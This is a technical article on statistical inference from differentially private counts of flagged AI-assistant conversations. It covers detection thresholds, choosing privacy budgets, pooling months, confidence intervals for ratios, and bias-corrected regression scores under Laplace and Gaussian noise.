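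A true count of 58 would pass that threshold only about half the time. At the example's rate of 1 in 10,000, with 100 expected flags, the noised count passes it in about 90% of months. A 95% chance of passing requires about 118 expected flags. The threshold applies to a single category that the analyst chose in advance. If she scans 100 categories with no flags in them, about five will have noised counts above 58 by chance. To keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5%, she would have to raise the threshold to 173.

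These thresholds are numbers of flags, so a larger sample lets an analyst detect lower rates. With ten million conversations instead of one million, 58 flags would correspond to about 6 in a million instead of 58 in a million.

### Choosing ε and the sample size

A regulator who is negotiating with a provider can run the variance formula backwards to find what a target precision requires. For rare flags, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, and it is easiest to work with M = np, the expected number of flags. If the standard error should be at most a fraction r of the rate, the formula requires

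M + σ² ≤ r²M².

With Laplace noise, σ² = 2Δ²/ε², where Δ is the sensitivity. The smallest ε that meets the target is then

ε = Δ × √(2 / (r²M² − M)).

With 100 expected flags and a target of 20%, the formula gives ε = 0.08 for conversation-level privacy and ε = 1.6 for user-level privacy with a cap of 20. With a target of 10%, the denominator is zero and no value of ε is large enough, because the sampling error alone is 10%. The provider would have to take a larger sample.

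Solving for the number of flags instead gives

M = (1 + √(1 + 4r²σ²)) / (2r²).

For a target of 10%, the analyst needs 100 expected flags without noise, 102 at ε = 1 and 407 at ε = 0.04. User-level privacy with a cap of 20 and ε = 1 requires 337. At a flag rate of 1 in 10,000, 407 expected flags require a sample of 4.07 million conversations, and at 1 in 100,000 they require 40.7 million. The regulator has to guess the rate beforehand, and guessing low is safer.

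The noise matters less as samples grow, because the sampling variance increases in proportion to the number of flags while the noise variance stays fixed. The two are equal when the expected number of flags is 2Δ²/ε², which is 2 at ε = 1 (800 with the cap of 20) and 1,250 at ε = 0.04. Karwa and Vadhan found the same pattern for the mean of normally distributed data in *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (2017). The part of their intervals' length due to privacy shrinks faster than the part due to sampling. They contrast this with a common belief that differential privacy reduces the effective sample size by a factor of ε.

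### Adding cells and pooling months

An analyst may want a total that the provider hasn't published. If the provider has published a count for each of the 50 US states, with separate Laplace noise at ε = 0.04, she can add them up. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √50 × 35.4, or 250, while the noise in a single national count at the same ε would have a standard deviation of only 35.4. She should use the broadest count available instead of adding up small cells.

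Adding months together also increases the noise in the total, but the number of flags grows faster. At ε = 0.04, twelve months of a million conversations each would contain about 1,200 flags. The variance of the total is 1,200 from sampling plus 12 × 1,250 from the noise, so the standard deviation is 127, or 11% of the count, compared with 37% for a single month. The result is an average for the year, so it can't show whether misuse rose in the autumn.

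This gain depends on the provider using a new privacy budget each month. According to Kao and Reiter, the ε values of statistics published from the same data add up, but if the statistics come from separate sets of records, the overall ε is only the largest of them. Each conversation happens in one month, so under conversation-level privacy a provider can publish twelve monthly counts at ε = 0.04 and guarantee ε = 0.04 for the year. Under user-level privacy, the same person can appear in every month's data, so twelve counts at ε = 1 add up to ε = 12 for someone who was active all year.

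A provider that won't accept ε = 12 has to divide a fixed privacy budget among the months. The next table shows how this affects the estimate with a cap of 20 flagged conversations per user per month.

| Release | Expected flags | Total standard deviation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, ε = 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Twelve months, ε = 1 for each | 1,200 | 104 | 9% |
| Twelve months, ε = 1 shared equally | 1,200 | 1,176 | 98% |
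| One count for the whole year, ε = 1 | 1,200 | 341 | 28% |

Splitting the privacy budget across twelve months multiplies the noise in each monthly count by twelve, which makes the pooled estimate almost useless. A single annual count is much better, but it is hardly more precise than a one-month count that uses the whole budget, because the most one user can add to the count also rises from 20 to 240.

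OpenAI's Signals data could be pooled across months, since its privacy guarantee covers individual messages. If a table of flagged messages had noise with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the classifier flagged 1 message in 10,000, a monthly sample of 100,000 would contain about 10 flags, with a total standard deviation of 4. Pooling twelve months would cut the relative error from 40% to 12%. These figures assume a simple random sample and ignore OpenAI's weighting.

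Many analysts may find this arithmetic harder than it looks, but in a study of Wikipedia data users by Triedman and colleagues, 14 of the 15 participants gave a correct interval around a single count for both the differentially private and the rounded data. They used daily counts of page views by country, and the documentation for the differentially private version gave a 95% margin of 35.7 views for each count. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (2023) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation came to release those counts.

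The participants then had to average one page's views over ten days and give an interval for the average. With independent noise, the margin shrinks by a factor of √10, from 35.7 to 11.3. With rounding, the average can be off by as much as a single count, because every day's figure could be off in the same direction by nearly the same amount. Only three participants got this right, and two of them had recently taken or taught a statistics course. Several others expected the uncertainty to grow with each added day, and one compared it to compound interest. They may have been thinking of the ten-day total, whose margin grows to 113.

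The study was small and most participants had little or no experience with differential privacy, so it can't show how common the mistake is among specialists. Triedman and colleagues recommend software that carries the noise distribution through each step of an analysis and calculates the interval automatically. A provider could also publish a few worked examples, including one for a pooled rate.

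### Ratios of two noised counts

Questions about trends, such as whether misuse has doubled since last year or whether one region has a higher rate than another, often involve a ratio. If both counts are noised, the ratio contains error from both, and error in the denominator can be especially damaging.

Noise in a denominator matters little if the denominator is large. Lin, Bun and colleagues consider noised denominators in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023), where the sample size may itself be private. If a provider added noise at ε = 0.04 to a total of a million conversations, the error in the total would be about 0.004%, which an analyst can ignore. The error can be a problem when she divides by a count of flags, which is usually much smaller.

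Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, give a method for comparing two rates. Let W₁ and W₂ be noised counts from samples of n₁ and n₂ conversations, with the same noise variance σ². The estimated ratio of the rates is (W₁/n₁)/(W₂/n₂), and the variance of its logarithm is approximately

1/W₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/W₂ − 1/n₂ + σ²(1/W₁² + 1/W₂²).

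The terms with σ² come from the privacy noise and the others from sampling. An analyst can calculate both parts from the published figures and see which is larger. To get a 95% interval, she adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors on the log scale and converts the endpoints back.

Suppose the noised count rises from 200 flags to 400 between two samples of a million conversations, at ε = 0.04. The estimated ratio is 2 and the interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the rate has clearly risen. If the count rises from 100 to 200, the ratio is again 2, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 4.5, so the increase could be noise. Without the privacy noise, the interval for this second case would have been 1.6 to 2.5.

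Shoham and Ligett tried their method on published medical trials. In a trial of aspirin, with 104 heart attacks in one group and 189 in the other, Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 widened the interval for the ratio from 0.264 to 0.298. In a small trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, where 51 of 55 treated patients and 38 of 52 untreated patients survived, the average width rose from 0.461 to 140.9.

That last average overstates the problem because a handful of the 100,000 simulated noise draws reduced the count of 38 to 1, the minimum the method allows, and produced intervals millions of units wide. A typical interval would be about 1.1 wide. The published widths also fit Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε, not the 1/ε that the paper states, so noise at a given ε should widen the intervals less than the paper's results suggest.

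When the denominator could be close to zero, an older method due to Fieller is more reliable. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it as a series of tests. If the true ratio of the two expected counts is c, then W₁ − cW₂ has an average of zero and a variance of v₁ + c²v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the total variances of the two counts. The analyst keeps every value of c for which

|W₁ − cW₂| ≤ 1.96 × √(v₁ + c²v₂).

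For equal samples with counts of 400 and 200, Fieller's method gives an interval of 1.4 to 3.3, close to the one from the logarithmic method. With counts of 150 and 50, the logarithmic method gives 0.7 to 13.4, but Fieller's method accepts every ratio from 0.98 upwards. At ε = 0.04, a noised count of 50 is compatible with a true count of zero, so the data can't rule out an arbitrarily large ratio.

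An interval without an upper limit correctly describes what the data can support. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits for ratios, cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. An analyst can check whether the denominator is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If it isn't, she should report only a lower limit for the ratio, or pool more months before dividing.

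Fieller's method assumes that the errors are roughly normal, which suits Gaussian noise better than Laplace. With Laplace noise, an analyst can simulate W₁ − cW₂ for each candidate ratio instead of using the factor of 1.96.

*Bayesian Methods to Improve The Accuracy of Differentially Private Measurements* (Janicki, Holan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a Bayesian method whose prior excludes impossible values. The method was developed for US Census Bureau tables of average family size, a ratio of people to households that noise can make negative or impossibly large when the counts are small. The prior allows no negative counts and no average below two people per family. For flagged conversations, an equivalent prior would allow no negative counts and no category with more flags than conversations. These limits prevent absurd ratios, but when the denominator is close to zero, the upper end of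 the interval depends heavily on the prior.

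## Building a corrected score for regressions and other nonlinear questions

An analyst can put a noised count W in place of the true count X wherever her formula only multiplies X by constants and adds. This is why the estimate of a single flag rate needed no correction. If the formula contains a square, an exponential or some other curved function f, then f(W) is wrong on average. For a smooth f and noise with variance σ²,

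E[f(W) | X] ≈ f(X) + ½ f″(X) σ²,

where the second derivative f″ measures how sharply f curves. The extra term is a bias, so it doesn't shrink as she adds more countries or months. Calmon, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Functions of Private Statistics in Postprocessing*, show how general the problem is under Laplace noise. Among functions that are twice differentiable and grow no faster than a polynomial, only straight lines are free of this bias.

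Three questions a regulator might ask involve nonlinear functions. Measuring how much flag rates vary between countries requires squares. Testing whether incidents rise with usage usually means a Poisson regression, which contains an exponential. Finding what predicts whether a region has any incidents usually means a logistic regression, which contains an S-shaped curve. Squares and exponentials have simple corrections under all the common types of privacy noise, but the S-shaped curve does not.

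### How much flag rates vary between countries

As in the regression example earlier, squaring a noised count W adds the noise variance σ² on average, so W² − σ² is an unbiased estimate of X², the square of the true count. This correction works for Gaussian noise, Laplace noise and any other noise with mean zero and a known variance. Calmon and colleagues extend the correction to all polynomials, if the analyst knows enough moments of the noise. For example, with symmetric noise, the corrected version of X³ is W³ − 3σ²W.

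Suppose a provider samples a million conversations from each of eight countries and counts the flags. It then adds discrete Laplace noise at ε = 0.04, which has a variance of 1,250.

| Country | True flags X | Noise V | Noised count W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −18 | 62 |
| B | 130 | 18 | 148 |
| C | 118 | −23 | 95 |
| D | 131 | 40 | 171 |
| E | 88 | −48 | 40 |
| F | 65 | 53 | 118 |
| G | 140 | −7 | 133 |
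| H | 104 | −15 | 89 |

The analyst sees only the last column. Each country has a million conversations, so each count is also a rate per million. The noised counts average 107, and their squared deviations from that average sum to 13,556. Dividing by 7, one less than the number of countries, gives an uncorrected variance of 1,937, or a standard deviation of 44 flags per million. Subtracting the noise variance of 1,250 gives a corrected variance of 687 and a standard deviation of 26. The true counts have a variance of 740 and a standard deviation of 27, so the uncorrected standard deviation is about 60% too high.

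Part of the remaining variance comes from sampling error. For rare flags, the variance of this error is about equal to the expected count, so to get the spread of the underlying rates, the analyst also needs to subtract the average count of 107. This leaves a variance of 580, or a standard deviation of 24.

If the sample sizes differ, she works with the rates W/n and subtracts the average of σ²/n² over the countries. The smallest samples contribute most of the noise. The noise in a country's rate has a standard deviation of 35 flags per million for a sample of a million conversations, and 707 per million for a sample of 50,000. Ranking countries by noised rate would therefore tend to put those with the smallest samples at both the top and the bottom.

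The correction removes the bias but not the random error. With eight countries, the corrected variance has a standard error of about 1,200, so it is close to the true value here only by luck. Another draw of the noise could easily have made it negative. With 200 countries and a similar spread, the standard error would be about 240.

### Whether incidents rise with usage

Suppose a researcher has the number of reported fraud incidents Y in each of many small regions, along with a noised count W of conversations on a related topic. A Poisson regression assumes that Y has a Poisson distribution with mean exp(α + βX), so each additional conversation multiplies the expected number of incidents by e^β. With exact data, the score has one part for α and one for β:

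Y − exp(α + βX),

XY − X exp(α + βX).

The researcher adds up each part over the regions and finds the α and β that make both sums zero. She can replace X with W in the term XY if the privacy noise is independent of Y, but the exponentials need a correction.

For Gaussian noise, the average of exp(βV) is exp(β²σ²/2), so

E[exp(βW) | X] = exp(βX + β²σ²/2).

Dividing exp(βW) by exp(β²σ²/2) therefore corrects the first exponential. To correct the second, we differentiate both sides with respect to β:

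E[W exp(βW) | X] = (X + βσ²) exp(βX + β²σ²/2).

The corrected score is then

Y − exp(α + βW − β²σ²/2),

WY − (W − βσ²) exp(α + βW − β²σ²/2).

If σ is the same in every region, the factor exp(−β²σ²/2) changes only the estimate of the intercept α. The shift from W to W − βσ² corrects the slope. At β = 0.01 and σ = 35.4, the exponential is about 6% too large without the correction, and the shift is 12.5 conversations. In regions with tens of thousands of conversations, noise of this size would hardly matter, so the researcher could skip the correction.

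The same steps work for other noise distributions. Let M(t) be the average of e^(tV), known as the moment-generating function. Then e^(tW)/M(t) averages to e^(tX) over the noise, and differentiating k times with respect to t gives a corrected version of X^k e^(tX). Torres proves this result for discrete Gaussian noise, where

M(t) = Σᵥ e^(tv) ρ(v)

and ρ(v) is the probability that the noise equals v. Setting k = 2 and t = 0 gives W² minus the noise variance, as before. The table shows the two corrections that a Poisson regression needs.

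| Noise | Corrected version of e^(βX) | Corrected version of X e^(βX) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | e^(βW − β²σ²/2) | (W − βσ²) e^(βW − β²σ²/2) |
| Laplace | (1 − b²β²) e^(βW) | [(1 − b²β²)W − 2b²β] e^(βW) |
| Discrete Gaussian | e^(βW) / M(β) | [W − M′(β)/M(β)] e^(βW) / M(β) |

The Laplace corrections require β to be between −1/b and 1/b, because otherwise the average of e^(βW) is infinite. At ε = 0.04, where b is 25, the limit is 0.04 per conversation. At that slope, expected incidents would double with every 17 additional conversations.

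When σ is 1 or more, the Gaussian and discrete Gaussian corrections in the table are practically identical, but they can differ for functions that curve more sharply. Torres, who also tested the Poisson correction on Census data, gives an example in which the logarithm of the expected outcome depends on the square of X and the noise is the sum of two discrete Gaussian draws with σ = 1. A Gaussian correction with the same variance still left the coefficient on the square shrunk by a median of 12.2% across 62 counties, compared with 48.7% for no correction. The discrete Gaussian correction recovered the right coefficient. The choice of distribution mattered here because the corrected curve changed noticeably within less than one unit, the smallest step that whole-number noise can take.

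### A general correction for Laplace noise

Under Laplace noise of scale b, the corrected version of a function m is

m(W) − b² m″(W).

Calmon and colleagues prove this for twice-differentiable functions that grow no faster than a polynomial. Torres extends the result to functions that grow exponentially at a rate below 1/b, which covers the Poisson score. Torres credits earlier corrections for Laplace noise to Hong and Tamer (2003).

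The proof takes two integrations by parts. For positive values of the noise,

∫₀^∞ m″(X + v) e^(−v/b) dv = −m′(X) − m(X)/b + (1/b²) ∫₀^∞ m(X + v) e^(−v/b) dv.

The integral over negative values has the same form, but with +m′(X) in place of −m′(X). When we add the two, the first derivatives cancel. Multiplying the sum by b/2 then gives

b² E[m″(W) | X] = E[m(W) | X] − m(X),

which rearranges to the result. As a check, the function m(x) = x² has a second derivative of 2, so its corrected version is W² − 2b². This agrees with the earlier correction because 2b² is the variance of Laplace noise.

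Calmon and colleagues also prove that the correction is essentially unique, so an analyst whose corrected estimate is very noisy can't find a more precise unbiased estimate based on the same W. She has to accept some bias or get more data.

Discrete Laplace noise has an even more flexible correction. Hillebrand, Imola and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy by Postprocessing the Discrete Laplace Mechanism*, replace the second derivative with a difference between neighbouring values:

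f(W) − c × [f(W + 1) − 2f(W) + f(W − 1)], where c = p/(1 − p)² and p = e^(−ε).

This formula is for counts with sensitivity 1. The function f doesn't have to be smooth, but f(W) must have a finite average. For f(x) = x², the bracket equals 2, so the correction subtracts 2c, the variance of the noise. Hillebrand and colleagues show that no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance. Google's Urania system uses this type of noise, so an outsider who knew ε for a particular count could apply the formula directly.

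Ratios need an extra step because W can fall arbitrarily close to zero under Laplace noise, so 1/W has no finite average. If the true count must be at least some number L, such as 1, Calmon and colleagues replace 1/x below L with a polynomial that joins it smoothly, then apply the general formula. For W above L, the result is 1/W − 2b²/W³.

This estimate is unbiased but can be very imprecise. Calmon and colleagues used it to estimate the average of values between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.5 for the number of records and ε = 0.5 for the sum of the values. With 19 or fewer records, the estimate's standard deviation was greater than 1, so the estimate was less informative than the known range. For a ratio with a small denominator, an interval from Fieller's method is more useful.

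### What predicts whether a region has an incident

Now let Y be 1 if a region had at least one incident and 0 if it had none, and let X be its number of flagged conversations. Logistic regression sets the probability of an incident to F(α + βX), where F(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The two parts of the score are

Y − F(α + βX),

XY − X F(α + βX).

To correct the first part, the analyst needs a function h(W) that averages to F(α + βX) over the noise for every value of X. Under Gaussian noise no such function exists. To see why, write the average as an integral:

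E[h(W) | X = x] = ∫ h(w) × (1/(σ√(2π))) e^(−(w − x)²/2σ²) dw.

The right side still has a finite value if x is a complex number, because the Gaussian density falls off so quickly. It is also analytic, meaning that it has a derivative everywhere in the complex plane. The logistic curve F is infinite at u = iπ, where e^(−u) equals −1 and the denominator of F is zero. Two analytic functions that agree along the real line must also agree wherever both can be extended. But as α + βx approaches iπ, the integral stays finite and F grows without limit. The two sides therefore can't be equal for every real x, so no h works. The second part of the score fails for the same reason.

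Under Laplace noise this obstacle disappears. The Laplace density has a sharp corner at zero, so the average of h(W) doesn't have to be analytic. The general formula gives an exact corrected score. Writing F for F(α + βW), its two parts are

Y − F + b²β² F(1 − F)(1 − 2F),

WY − WF + b² [2β F(1 − F) + β² W F(1 − F)(1 − 2F)].

The correction is often small. Because F(1 − F)(1 − 2F) never exceeds about 0.096, the correction changes each predicted probability by at most 0.024 when b = 25 and β = 0.02.

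A provider's choice of noise can therefore determine which regressions outsiders can correct exactly. Gaussian noise is smaller when one message appears in many tables, but Laplace noise is easier to correct for. A regulator who expects to run logistic regressions has a reason to ask for Laplace noise in the tables she needs.

If the noise is Gaussian, the analyst can still estimate the same model with a different equation. Multiplying Y − F(α + βX) by 1 + exp(−α − βX) gives

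Y − 1 + Y exp(−α − βX).

This expression also averages to zero at the true α and β, but it contains only an exponential, which she can correct. With a matching equation for the slope, the pair is

Y − 1 + Y exp(−α − βW − β²σ²/2),

W(Y − 1) + Y (W + βσ²) exp(−α − βW − β²σ²/2).

Under the usual conditions, solving these equations gives estimates that approach the true values as the number of regions grows. These estimates are generally less precise than those the ordinary score would give with exact data, because they put a lot of weight on regions that had an incident despite a low predicted probability.

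A second approach assumes a distribution for the true counts. Nghiem, Ding and Wu (2024) use it on a harder version of this problem in *Logistic Regression Model for Differentially-Private Matrix Masking Data*. Their data had Gaussian noise, and a privacy procedure had also scrambled the records so that only totals, squares and cross-products were usable. They assume that X is normally distributed in each of the two groups, Y = 1 and Y = 0, with different means but the same variance. The logistic slope then equals the difference between the group means divided by the within-group variance.

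For regions, the analyst subtracts σ² from the variance of W within the groups. Suppose regions with an incident have 60 more flags on average, the variance of W within each group is 3,750, and σ² is 1,250. The corrected slope is 60/2,500 = 0.024, compared with 60/3,750 = 0.016 without the correction. This approach is simple, but it assumes normality, and counts of flagged conversations are often far from normal, with many small regions and a few very large ones. Nghiem and colleagues relax the assumption somewhat by letting the group means and the probability of an incident depend on other variables.

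### How many regions pass a threshold

A regulator may also want to know how many regions had at least k flagged conversations. The function to correct is then a step function, equal to 0 below k and 1 at k and above. Under ordinary Gaussian noise, there is again no correction that works for every real value of X, because averaging over Gaussian noise always produces a smooth function. But true counts are whole numbers, so the correction only has to work at whole-number values of X.

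Torres shows that such a correction exists for discrete Gaussian noise. It has the form

Σⱼ r(j) m(W − j),

where m is the function to correct and the weights r(j) exactly undo the noise. These weights are so large that the correction is useless for a threshold at realistic noise levels.

To find their size, let φ(ω) be the average of cos(ωV) over the noise. Undoing the noise means dividing by φ, so the weights must satisfy

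Σⱼ r(j) cos(jω) = 1/φ(ω).

At ω = π, the cosine is 1 for even noise values and −1 for odd ones. So φ(π) is the probability that the noise is even minus the probability that it is odd. The wider the noise, the closer these two probabilities are. A standard identity, the Poisson summation formula, turns φ(ω) into a sum of terms proportional to exp(−σ²(ω + 2πk)²/2), one for each whole number k. At ω = π, the terms for k = 0 and k = −1 are equal and the rest are negligible, which gives

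φ(π) ≈ 2 exp(−π²σ²/2).

In Torres's formula, the weights alternate in sign, so every term r(j) cos(jπ) is positive at ω = π. The absolute values of the weights therefore sum to 1/φ(π), or about ½ exp(π²σ²/2). This sum is about 70 at σ = 1 and 2.3 trillion at σ = 2.43, the standard deviation worked out earlier for Signals. At σ = 35.4 it has more than 2,600 digits.

For the step function, the weights are symmetric and add up to 1, so the corrected value is (1 + r(0))/2 when W = k and (1 − r(0))/2 when W = k − 1. These values are about 7.1 and −6.1 at σ = 1, and about plus and minus 31 billion at σ = 2.43. The true value is either 0 or 1, and no realistic number of regressions would average out errors that large.

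A logistic curve is less of a problem under discrete Gaussian noise if its slope, β, is gentle. The weights are large because they restore differences between neighbouring whole numbers, and a gentle curve varies very little on that scale. The curve's variation at frequency ω falls roughly like exp(−πω/β), while the correction multiplies it by about exp(σ²ω²/2). At ω = π, the product stays small if β is below 2/σ², which is 0.34 per flag at σ = 2.43 but only 0.0016 at σ = 35.4.

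Discrete Laplace noise allows a much better threshold estimate. In Hillebrand and colleagues' formula, the corrected step function equals 1 + c when W is k, −c when W is k − 1, and the usual 0 or 1 otherwise. The constant c is 0.92 at ε = 1 and 625 at ε = 0.04. Suppose 100 regions have no flags and the regulator estimates how many have at least one. Her estimate has a standard deviation of about 11 regions at ε = 1, which is imprecise but may be usable. At ε = 0.04 it is about 1,240, more than twelve times the number of regions.

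### Noise designed for easy correction

A provider could also choose noise that makes corrections easy. Lu, Chen and Qiu (2025), in *Versatile differentially private learning for general loss functions*, propose zero-inflated Laplace noise, which leaves a random share q of the records unchanged and adds Laplace noise to the rest. An analyst can then correct almost any loss function, meaning a function she minimises to fit a model, such as a negative log-likelihood.

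With one variable, the method works as follows. Let λ² be the variance of the Laplace noise and W₁ the released value. The analyst adds her own Laplace noise, with variance qλ², to get a second value W₂. The total noise in W₂ then has exactly the Laplace distribution with variance λ². Let A be the average of the loss ℓ when a record has this full amount of noise. Then

E[ℓ(W₂) | X] = A,

E[ℓ(W₁) | X] = q ℓ(X) + (1 − q) A.

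Solving for ℓ(X) gives

ℓ(X) = (1/q) E[ℓ(W₁) | X] − ((1 − q)/q) E[ℓ(W₂) | X].

The analyst therefore minimises the sum of ℓ(W₁)/q − (1 − q)ℓ(W₂)/q over the records. She needs no derivatives or complex numbers, and the loss can have corners or jumps. Lu and colleagues apply the method to logistic regression and to quantile regression, which estimates medians and other percentiles using a loss with a corner.

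This flexibility reduces precision and weakens privacy. If q is 0.05, the analyst takes 20 times one loss minus 19 times the other, which magnifies random error. Lu and colleagues offer a second version for smooth loss functions and show that it has a smaller variance in linear regression.

The weaker privacy is a more serious problem. Because the mechanism releases a share q of the records unchanged, the δ in its privacy guarantee has to be larger than q. In one example from Lu and colleagues, q is 0.05, ε is 0.8 and δ is 0.17. The δ in Signals is billions of times smaller. If a provider used this mechanism on a table of 200 regional counts with q = 0.05, it would publish about ten of them exactly. Readers could tell which ones, because the exact counts would be whole numbers and the noised ones almost never would be. Discrete Laplace noise is a better choice for tables of counts, because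 it also allows exact corrections for functions with corners and jumps, and its guarantee has δ = 0.

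## How well corrected estimates perform, and the alternatives

A corrected score is right on average over many draws of the privacy noise, but a regulator has only one draw. How close her estimate is to the truth depends on how much random error the correction adds and on whether the corrected equations have a usable solution. In the closest test, on US Census data, the correction produced large gains when each regression had hundreds or thousands of rows. With a few dozen rows, it can fail completely, and other methods may do better.

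### A test on Census data

Outsiders can rarely check a provider's noise directly, but Torres could because the Census Bureau published both the exact number of housing units in each census block in 2020 and noised counts of occupied and vacant units, which add up to a noised version of that number. According to the Bureau's stated settings, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 14.87. Across 232,212 blocks in New York State, the differences between the noised sums and the exact counts had a standard deviation of 14.85, and a formal test found no departure from the stated distribution.

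Torres kept the real housing counts and simulated an outcome for each block from a Poisson distribution. The expected outcome rose by 22% with every 50 extra housing units, a slope of 0.20. Torres then drew new noise 1,000 times and estimated the slope separately in each of the state's 62 counties, with and without the Poisson correction. The benchmark was the slope estimated from the exact counts and the same outcomes, so the errors below come from the privacy noise alone.

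| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute bias | 0.0379 | 0.0001 |
| Median root mean squared error | 0.0384 | 0.0062 |

Without correction, the bias is about 19% of the true slope. The correction reduced root mean squared error, which combines bias with random variation, in 58 of the 62 counties and left it nearly unchanged in the other four. The corrected estimates varied more from draw to draw in all 62 counties, but this extra variation was usually much smaller than the bias the correction removed.

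Like regions with few flagged conversations, the blocks had small counts relative to the noise. The median block had 16 housing units, the noise was nearly as large as the count, and some noised counts were as low as −58. But the median county had 2,510 blocks, far more rows than an outsider can expect from a usage report. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rows, so in a table of 50 regions the typical error would rise from 0.0062 to about 0.044, which is as large as the bias that the correction removes.

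The outcomes weren't rare either, averaging ten per block, or about 25,000 in the median county. If they had averaged 0.1 per block, chance variation in the outcomes alone would have given the slope a standard error of about 0.13, more than three times the uncorrected bias. For a regulator studying rare incidents in one such county, that variation would be a bigger problem than the privacy noise. Torres also simulated the outcomes from the same model that the regression assumed, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

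The 12.2% shrinkage from a Gaussian correction, mentioned earlier, comes from a different model, in which the expected outcome fell by a factor of about 400 within five housing units of its peak. Torres calculated the shrinkage for an unlimited number of simulated outcomes and noise draws, so more data would not remove it. But few relationships between flags and incidents are likely to be that steep.

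### Several solutions, or none

Huang (2014), in *Corrected Score with Sizable Covariate Measurement Error*, found that when measurement error is large, the corrected equations for a Poisson regression often have multiple solutions or fail to yield an estimate, and the estimates are often skewed. These problems could persist even in large samples.

The cause is easier to see with one equation instead of two. If we solve the first part of the corrected score for the intercept α and substitute the result into the second part, the slope β has to satisfy G(β) = 0, where

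G(β) = ΣWY/ΣY − ΣW e^(βW)/Σe^(βW) + M′(β)/M(β).

W is the noised count, Y is the number of incidents, and M is the moment-generating function of the noise. The first term averages the noised counts, weighted by incidents. The second averages them with weights that increasingly favour large counts as β rises. With exact data there is no third term, so G falls steadily and normally crosses zero once.

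The third term is the correction, which equals βσ² for Gaussian noise. It rises without limit as β grows, while the second term can never exceed the largest count in the table. So G rises when it should fall, at both large positive and large negative β. Huang attributes the trouble to this reversal at the extremes. If G falls through zero somewhere in the middle, it must also rise through zero on each side, which gives at least three solutions. If the noise is large, G may never fall as far as zero.

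This happens with the eight countries from the earlier example, whose noised flag counts were 62, 148, 95, 171, 40, 118, 133 and 89. Suppose they had 8, 14, 12, 14, 9, 7, 15 and 10 reported incidents. The exact flag counts would give a slope of 0.0105, and ignoring the noise gives 0.0044. The noise was Laplace with b = 25, so the corrected equation takes these values:

| β | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
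|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(β) | −36.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 11.1 |

G is decreasing between −0.01 and 0.01, as it should be, but it turns upwards before it reaches zero. The only solution is at about −0.023, where G is increasing. If a program reported this solution, the regulator would conclude that incidents fall by 2.3% with each extra flag, when they actually rise by about 1%.

An analyst can catch this by plotting G over a wide range and accepting only a solution where it crosses from positive to negative. Torres used this rule, following Huang. The analyst can also check, before fitting anything, that the variance of the noised counts, Var(W), is clearly larger than the noise variance, σ². This is necessary because the slope of G at β = 0 is −(Var(W) − σ²). In the eight countries, the difference between the two variances was 687 with a standard error of about 1,200, so there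 was no evidence that Var(W) was larger.

A reasonable rule is to require a difference of at least three standard errors. For roughly normal data, this takes about 18/λ² rows, where λ is the share of Var(W) that isn't noise. That is about 40 rows if two thirds of the variance is real and about 160 if one third is. Even the smallest county in the Census experiment had 430 blocks.

Skewness is harder to see in a single estimate, but the analyst can check for it by simulating several hundred tables from her fitted model, adding new noise to each and repeating the whole estimation. If the simulated estimates have a long tail on one side, she should take her interval from their percentiles, because adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors assumes symmetry.

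Huang adds equations that constrain the derivatives of the corrected score so that it keeps the right direction. Huang calls the result a trend-constrained corrected score and reports that it can also be substantially more precise.

### Linear regression with several noisy variables

The largest dataset for which researchers have built such corrections describes web links shared on Facebook and has over 40 trillion cell values. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) explains that each count has Gaussian noise whose variance depends on the type of interaction, such as a click or a share.

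Evans and King developed their estimator in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* for linear regression on these data. It extends the one-variable correction by subtracting the known noise variances from the covariance matrix of the noisy predictors. If A is that matrix, S contains the noise variances and c contains the predictors' covariances with the outcome, the corrected slopes are

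(A − S)⁻¹ c.

An analyst who ignores S can get the sign of an effect wrong. Suppose a regulator uses regional counts of two types of flag to predict incidents. The true counts of each type have a variance of 2,500 and a correlation of 0.8, and their true slopes are 1 and −0.3. If noise of variance 1,250 is added to both counts, the uncorrected regression gives slopes of 0.46 and 0.09 in a large sample. The second slope becomes positive because noise in the first count hides part of that count's effect, and the regression attributes some of it to the correlated second count. Subtracting 1,250 from each diagonal entry of A restores the true slopes.

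The method needs only covariances, so it is fast even on very large datasets. Evans and King released it as an R package called PrivacyUnbiased, and Facebook has a Python version called svinfer. The Facebook data are not much like misuse data, because they include only links with at least about 100 public shares. The correction also cannot restore missing records, which turned out to be a problem in this dataset.

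A noised count is much easier to handle when it is the outcome. In a Poisson regression of flag counts on exactly known regional variables, the outcome enters the score only through sums, so the slopes need no correction. The ordinary standard errors are too small because the outcome varies more than a Poisson variable, but robust standard errors can allow for that. If a Poisson program rejects negative outcomes, as many do, the analyst should solve the score equations directly instead of replacing negative counts with zero.

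### When noise is added to every record

*Analysis of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested essentially the same correction in a much harder setting, where a data holder adds Gaussian noise to every value in every record and releases the whole dataset. The paper simulated a simple linear regression with both coefficients equal to 1, using 500 to 100,000 records and ε from 0.1 to 5, with 1,000 trials to check the intervals. For comparison, it ran a method that adds noise only to the few totals a regression needs.

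The table shows the median absolute errors with a normally distributed predictor.

| Records and ε | Noise in every record, corrected | Noise in the totals only |
|---|---|---|
| 500, ε = 1 | 2.029 | 0.342 |
| 100,000, ε = 1 | 1.111 | 0.128 |
| 100,000, ε = 5 | 0.276 | 0.128 |

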